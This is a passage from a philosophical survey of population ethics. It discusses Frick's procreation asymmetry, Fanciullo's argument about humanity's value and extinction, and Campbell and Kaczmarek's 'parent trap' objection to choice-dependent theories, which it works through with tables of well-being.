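Bykvist and Campbell's last objections concern the non-identity problem. Suppose you can create a moderately happy child, a different child who would be very happy, or nobody. Frick wants to say that you have reason to create the very happy child rather than the moderately happy one, but no reason to create either rather than nobody. He appeals to the further principle that if you create anyone, you have reason to want that person's life to go as well as possible, regardless of what is feasible. Bykvist and Campbell ask what "as well as possible" means if there is no upper limit to how happy someone could be.

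They then consider how a reason to want something could become a reason to act. One possibility is that you should regret that a child is less than maximally happy, and regret it less the happier the child is. This favours creating the very happy child over the moderately happy one, but it favours creating nobody over creating either, because then there is nothing to regret. Another possibility is that you should welcome a happy life, and welcome it more the happier it is. This also ranks the two children correctly, but it seems to give you a reason to create either of them. Frick could stipulate that reasons for regret affect what you should do and reasons for welcoming a life do not, but then he would be restating the asymmetry.

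Frick's own writings suggest a reply to the central objection. He says that reasons regarding a person can count against an outcome only if the person exists in it. Tommy's misery can therefore count against the outcome where you create him, but nothing about Adam can count against the outcome where you create nobody, because he doesn't exist in it. This distinguishes the two cases without directly assuming that misery matters more than happiness. But Adam exists in the outcome where you create him, so his happiness could count in favour of it. To exclude this, Frick would have to add that such reasons can only count against outcomes, which is another asymmetry that needs explaining.

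Frick could also say that explanation has to stop somewhere. In his dissertation, he wrote that a conclusive argument against his opponents would be hard to find and was unnecessary, since even some opponents of the asymmetry find it intuitive. But he also required a successful account to answer basic challenges without begging the question, and Bykvist and Campbell apply that requirement to his own account.

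### What the objections imply about extinction

Bykvist and Campbell draw no conclusion about extinction, but their argument bears on Frick's earlier paper, *On the survival of humanity*. Frick says in a note there that the paper's account of conditional value restates points from the theory they criticise. If that theory fails, Frick loses one explanation of why a trillion missing happy lives would give us no reason to prevent extinction. The claim could still be true, and it might rest on another theory or on intuition alone. A follower of Frick could also still use parity to answer the greediness objection.

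Their final objections have more specific implications, neither of which Frick wants. If we should regret every life that falls short of the maximum, then each of the trillion later people in the earlier example gives us a reason to let humanity end, however happy they would be. If we should instead welcome happy lives, and this gives us reason to create them, then each happy life is a reason for humanity to survive.

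Frick's argument from final value does not depend on the disputed theory. Someone who thinks we have reason to create people because their lives would be happy can also think humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, and would then have two kinds of reason to prevent extinction.

### How much humanity's existence is worth

In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) objects to Frick's argument from final value and to all other views on which humanity's existence has some value beyond the well-being of future people. These include a view by Samuel Scheffler and one by Kaczmarek and Beard, who hold that extinction would wrong past people by making their sacrifices for the future pointless. Fanciullo compares these views with one on which only the sum of well-being matters.

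Fanciullo's argument is about how bad future lives would have to be before extinction was preferable. Suppose there will be a trillion more people, each with a life either barely worth living, at +1, or barely not worth living, at −1. If all the lives are at +1, survival is better than extinction. If all are at −1, Fanciullo expects Frick to agree that survival is worse. If half the lives are at each level, the total is zero. As the good lives are then replaced with bad ones, one at a time, survival must at some point stop being better than extinction.

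If it stops being better after the first change, when the total is −2, humanity's final value seems to be no more than two units, less than half the value of Adam's life. If it stops later, the defender has to say where. A final value of 100 billion units would put that point at 450 billion good lives and 550 billion bad ones, but Fanciullo sees no principled reason for choosing that figure over another.

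Parity does not remove the difficulty. Even if many of the mixed futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, there would still have to be a first future that was worse. Fanciullo admits that this does not prove such views false, because there may be a fact about how much humanity is worth even if we have no way of discovering it. He thinks our inability to identify it is a reason to prefer the simpler view.

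The best reply is to make humanity's value conditional on the quality of people's lives. In *Human extinction and conditional value*, published online in October 2025 and in a journal issue in January 2026, Fanciullo accepts much of this reply. He distinguishes outright views, on which humanity has additional value however people fare, from conditional views, on which it has that value only if certain conditions hold. He now argues that the recent attacks succeed against outright views but that many conditional views can avoid them entirely, although he thinks a further challenge remains. Frick's remark that misery would outweigh or cancel the reason to preserve humanity is compatible with either kind of view. If misery outweighs the reason, he has to say how much misery it takes, but if misery cancels it, he can say that humanity's value disappears when the total becomes negative.

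The point at which the value disappears then does not show how large it was. Suppose humanity's existence is worth 100 billion units as long as total well-being is not negative. Extinction becomes preferable after the first good life turns bad, just as it would if humanity were worth only one unit. But while the condition holds, preserving humanity could justify a sacrifice of up to 100 billion units by people now alive, which comparing survival with extinction alone cannot show. The drawback is that one slightly worse life destroys 100 billion units of value at once. A defender could let the value fade gradually as lives get worse, but would then have to say how quickly.

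Fanciullo's preferred view avoids these choices, but Owen Clifton, who took a doctorate at Queen's University, describes a problem with it in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* Losing a utopian future seems terrible and losing a dystopian one does not, even though the dystopia could contain more total happiness. The 71 trillion barely good lives from the Repugnant Conclusion contain more total happiness than a trillion excellent ones, so on Fanciullo's view, losing them would be worse.

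## The 2025 argument against choice-dependent theories

Frick tried to explain the procreation asymmetry through our reasons for creating people. Other philosophers use choice-dependent theories to defend the weaker version of the asymmetry, which concerns only what is permissible. On such a theory, a generation that had no children might do nothing wrong, because the people it could have created would never exist and so would not count. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) argue in *The Parent Trap* that all the choice-dependent theories in the literature fail to capture the asymmetry.

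### How a choice settles who counts

The simplest of these theories is moral actualism, which holds that an act is permissible if and only if no alternative would have been better for actual people. Actual people are all those who ever exist, so the agent's choice partly determines who they are.

Campbell and Kaczmarek's first table shows a choice between creating a miserable child at −5, whom they call Adam (not the Adam of the earlier examples), and creating nobody. According to moral actualism, if you create him, you have acted wrongly, because he is an actual person for whom the alternative would have been better. If you create nobody, you have done nothing wrong. Now suppose you can create Eve, at +10, or nobody. If you create nobody, you have again done nothing wrong, because there is no actual Eve for whom that is worse. So moral actualism seems to imply both halves of the asymmetry.

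This reasoning depends on the assumption that never existing can be better or worse for a person than existing, which Campbell questioned in his 2020 paper with Bykvist. He and Kaczmarek adopt it mainly to simplify the exposition. They suggest that a sceptic could instead compare sums of actual people's well-being, to which someone who never exists adds nothing.

Moral actualism has well-known faults. As with Tommy earlier, it implies that creating the miserable child is wrong only if you actually create him, whereas most people would call it wrong either way. A worse problem arises if you must create either one person at −5 or a different person at −100. Whichever person you create would have been better off if you had created the other. So if you create the person at −5, moral actualism implies that you ought to have created the one at −100.

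Caspar Hare described an alternative that Campbell and Kaczmarek call conditional maximisation. It assesses each act by the interests of the people who would exist if you performed it. On this theory, creating the miserable child is wrong whether or not you do it, and you may create Eve or not. The theory's verdicts don't vary with what you choose, so it is choice-dependent only in the loose sense that whose interests count depends on which act is being assessed.

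Spencer proposes a third theory, stable actualism, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*. An option is stable if no alternative is better for actual people, and none would be better for the people who would exist if you chose that option. If any options are stable, only those are permissible. Spencer thinks that if you create Eve, it would have been wrong not to, but if you don't create her, you have done nothing wrong. In his view, the obligation to create a happy person exists only when someone fulfils it, so nobody ever violates it.

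Spencer offers two ways to complete the theory for cases where no option is stable. On hardline actualism, every option in such a case is wrong. On hierarchical actualism, you should minimise regret, which is the amount by which you could have done better for the people who exist given your choice. In the choice between −5 and −100, the regrets are 5 and 100, so on hierarchical actualism you should create the person at −5, which is the sensible result.

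### The parent trap

Wilma can remain childless or have a child, Pebbles. Wilma has a genetic disease that would make her child miserable, though even a miserable child would meet her emotional needs. If she takes a cure before conceiving, Pebbles will be happy, but the cure would be a severe financial and physical burden on Wilma. Campbell and Kaczmarek set aside the possibility of taking the cure and remaining childless.

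| Wilma's option | Wilma | Pebbles | Best option for the people who would then exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No child | 10 | Never exists | Child without the cure, which gives Wilma 12 |
| Child without the cure | 12 | −1 | Child after the cure, with a total of 12 against 11 |
| Child after the cure | 2 | 10 | Child after the cure, with a total of 12 |

Suppose first that Wilma must either remain childless or have a child after the cure. If she remains childless, only her own well-being counts, and 10 is better than 2. All the theories therefore permit her to remain childless.

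Suppose Wilma can also have a child without the cure. All the theories imply that this would be wrong, because she could do better for herself and Pebbles together. But adding the option changes what they imply about remaining childless. If she has no child, she is still the only person who counts, and she could have had 12. Having no child is therefore wrong on both moral actualism and conditional maximisation. The only permissible option is to take the cure and have Pebbles, which leaves Wilma at 2.

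Spencer's theories also imply that Wilma acts wrongly if she remains childless. In that case no option is stable, because having a child without the cure would be best for her but not for the people who would exist if she did it. Under hardline actualism, all three options are then wrong. Under hierarchical actualism, what she must do depends on the options' regrets, which are 2 for no child, 1 for a child without the cure and 0 for a child after it, so she must take the cure and have Pebbles.

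Campbell and Kaczmarek think a theory that supports the asymmetry should imply that if it would be wrong for Wilma to have a miserable child, she may remain childless. If people generally need not create happy children, Wilma surely need not do so when it would leave her 8 units worse off.

They also describe the trap in general terms. Compared with having no child, let the forbidden option make the parent better off by *i* and the happy-child option make the parent worse off by *j*. Let *k* be the difference between these two options for the child. They say that the theories require the parent to have the happy child whenever *k* is greater than *i* + *j*, as in Wilma's case, where 11 is greater than 2 + 8. But this holds only if the happy child's well-being is also at least *j*, as it is in her case. Otherwise having no child would be better for the people who exist in the happy-child option,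 and having the happy child would be wrong as well.

The forbidden option need not involve misery. Campbell and Kaczmarek describe a couple in a developing country who would be better off raising a child than having none. The child would do even better if they sent her to relatives in a rich country, but they would miss her so much that they would be no better off than if they had no child. If her gain from being sent away outweighs their loss, the theories imply that they must have the child and send her away.

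### Wilma's right to put herself first

A choice-dependent theorist could try to explain why Wilma may remain childless by adding a permission for people to give extra weight to their own interests. Campbell and Kaczmarek point out that the existing theories include no such permission, and they change the example to show that adding one would not be enough. Suppose you decide whether Pebbles will exist, your own well-being is not at stake, and Wilma is a stranger whose well-being would end up at 10, 12 or 2. The theories still require you to create a happy Pebbles and leave Wilma at 2. This seems no easier to accept than the original verdict, and the permission would not help because it applies only when your own interests are at stake.

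Their principle also faces a puzzle. Suppose Wilma can remain childless only by first destroying the cure. She must then choose between a well-being of 10 with no child and a well-being of 12 with a child at −1. Someone who counts both people's well-being might say that she must now have the miserable child, since the total is 11 rather than 10. Remaining childless would then have been permissible at the start, but she could not permissibly carry it out. Campbell and Kaczmarek answer that supporters of the asymmetry can deny that this is incoherent, or reject the pair of claims about the miserable child that leads to it. Rejecting the claims looks easier, because few people drawn to the asymmetry would think that Wilma must create a miserable child to gain 2 herself.

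### Two attempts to escape

Campbell and Kaczmarek construct two more versions of stable actualism that let Wilma remain childless. Both differ from Spencer's only when no option is stable.

On no dilemmas actualism, every option is permissible when no option is stable. If Wilma has no child, no option is stable, so she has done nothing wrong.

No regrets actualism is more selective. An option is "defeated" if some alternative would be better for the people who would exist under the original option. When no option is stable, the permissible options are those defeated by an option that is itself defeated. Having no child is defeated by having a child without the cure, which is defeated by having a child after the cure, so Wilma may remain childless. The rationale is that she shouldn't have to give up 10 because of a gain she would never be permitted to take.

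Both versions fail in a simpler case. Wilma can have no child and remain at a welfare level of 10, or have a child at −1,000 and rise to 11. Neither option is stable, because having no child is not best for Wilma, and having the child is not best for Wilma and the child together. No dilemmas actualism therefore permits her to create the child. No regrets actualism also permits it, because each option defeats the other. Both versions thus allow Wilma to create a person in extreme torment to gain one unit of welfare for herself, which contradicts the half of the asymmetry that hardly anyone disputes.

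Hierarchical actualism handles this case correctly, since having no child has a regret of 1 and having the child has a regret of 999. But it still faces the original problem. Campbell and Kaczmarek allow that some choice-dependent theory may avoid both problems, and say it is up to supporters of the approach to find one.

### What a defender can say

A defender could best reply that the asymmetry holds only other things being equal. Wilma's own well-being differs between her options, so strictly the asymmetry doesn't apply to her case. Spencer considers a similar case, in which one person can exist alone with a well-being of 10, exist at 11 alongside a second person at 1, or exist alongside that person with both at 5. He notes that if equality makes the last option better, hierarchical actualism implies that it is obligatory whatever the agent chooses. He doesn't treat this as a defect, and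 a defender could likewise accept the verdict about Wilma.

This reply is consistent with the asymmetry as stated but gives up much of its appeal. Spencer himself explains the half about happy people by the feeling that nobody does wrong by not creating a happy person. But on this theory, Wilma would do wrong by remaining childless, because she would have passed up a benefit she was forbidden to take.

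Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, draws the opposite lesson from a version of the same case where the first person has 12 in the middle option. Roberts argues that this person may settle for 10, because the extra 2 would leave a second person with 1 who could have had 5. On this view, the second person matters even if they never exist, so Roberts rejects moral actualism.

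A defender might also ask how much the asymmetry is worth saving. Campbell and Kaczmarek report that many philosophers find it intuitive, but that most participants in a 2020 experiment by Dean Spears reported intuitions against it. Jonas Aaron replied that the experiment did not test those intuitions properly, and Spears has answered him. Campbell and Kaczmarek observe that if the asymmetry turns out not to be deeply intuitive, choice-dependent theorists may have taken on awkward assumptions for little benefit. *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry* (2024) cites Richard Yetter Chappell's point that most people who deny any obligation to create happy people still think we have some reason to create them. That intuition fits the weaker version of the asymmetry but contradicts the stronger one.

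### A last generation with a third option

Campbell and Kaczmarek's argument extends naturally to a generation deciding whether to be the last, though they do not discuss extinction. Jonathan Glover imagined a pill that would make everyone alive as well off as possible but also infertile. In Roberts's version, present people have 10 each if all of them take it. If many refuse, present people have 8 each and future people have 10 each. Suppose there would be one future person for each present person, and treat the present generation as a single agent.

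If these are the only options, choice-dependent theories permit the generation to take the pill and die out painlessly. If it takes the pill, only present people count, and they prefer 10 to 8.

Now suppose the generation could also have children and use up the resources those children will need. Present people would have 12 units each and their children −1. All the theories forbid this, because each present person and child would have 11 in total when they could have had 18. But dying out is no longer best for present people, so it becomes wrong too. The regrets are 2 for dying out, 7 for exploiting the children and 0 for having happy children. The generation can avoid wrongdoing only by having happy children, which leaves each present person 2 units worse off than dying out would.

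| Options open to the generation | May it die out? |
|---|---|
| Die out, or have happy children | Yes |
| The same two, or exploit its children and have 12 each | No |
| The same two, or exploit its children and have only 9 each | Yes |

Whether voluntary extinction is permissible thus depends on whether exploiting the next generation would be profitable, even though exploiting it would be wrong. A new technology that made exploitation more profitable could make dying out wrong, and a law that reliably prevented exploitation could make dying out permissible again. This makes choice-dependent theories an unstable basis for believing that a contented last generation would do nothing wrong.

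This does little to support Parfit's side of the debate. Under moral actualism, dying out is wrong because each member of the last generation misses out on 2 units. The lives that would never be lived do not count against it, so the verdict would be the same whether the happy future contained ten billion people or a trillion.

Someone who thinks voluntary extinction is permissible needs a different theory, and several avoid this problem. Harm-minimisation theories measure harm by how far a person falls short of the best life they could have had, and count only people who exist. In the example with all three options, dying out causes 2 units of harm for each present person, having happy children causes 4, and exploiting the children causes 11. But dying out is then the only permissible option, so the theory would forbid the generation to make a modest sacrifice to continue humanity. Campbell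 and Kaczmarek do not endorse such theories either. In a working paper dated March 2026, *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, they prove that even the more sophisticated harm-avoidance theories face a dilemma. Those theories were designed partly to solve a problem with simpler ones, which require people to avoid creating good lives that could have been better.

Roberts offers a less demanding basis, the loss distinction thesis, which says that a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists in it. Roberts holds that the future people in Glover's case lose something by never existing, but that their loss does not make extinction worse. Jeff McMahan thinks that taking the pill would be worse, and that the explanation must refer to the people who would have had good lives. Roberts agrees that those people matter for their own sakes, but replies that McMahan still has to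 show that this kind of loss matters. McMahan's main argument is that a possible child's misery counts against creating that child, so a possible child's happiness should count in favour. Roberts answers that the miserable child exists in the outcome where the loss occurs, while the happy child does not.
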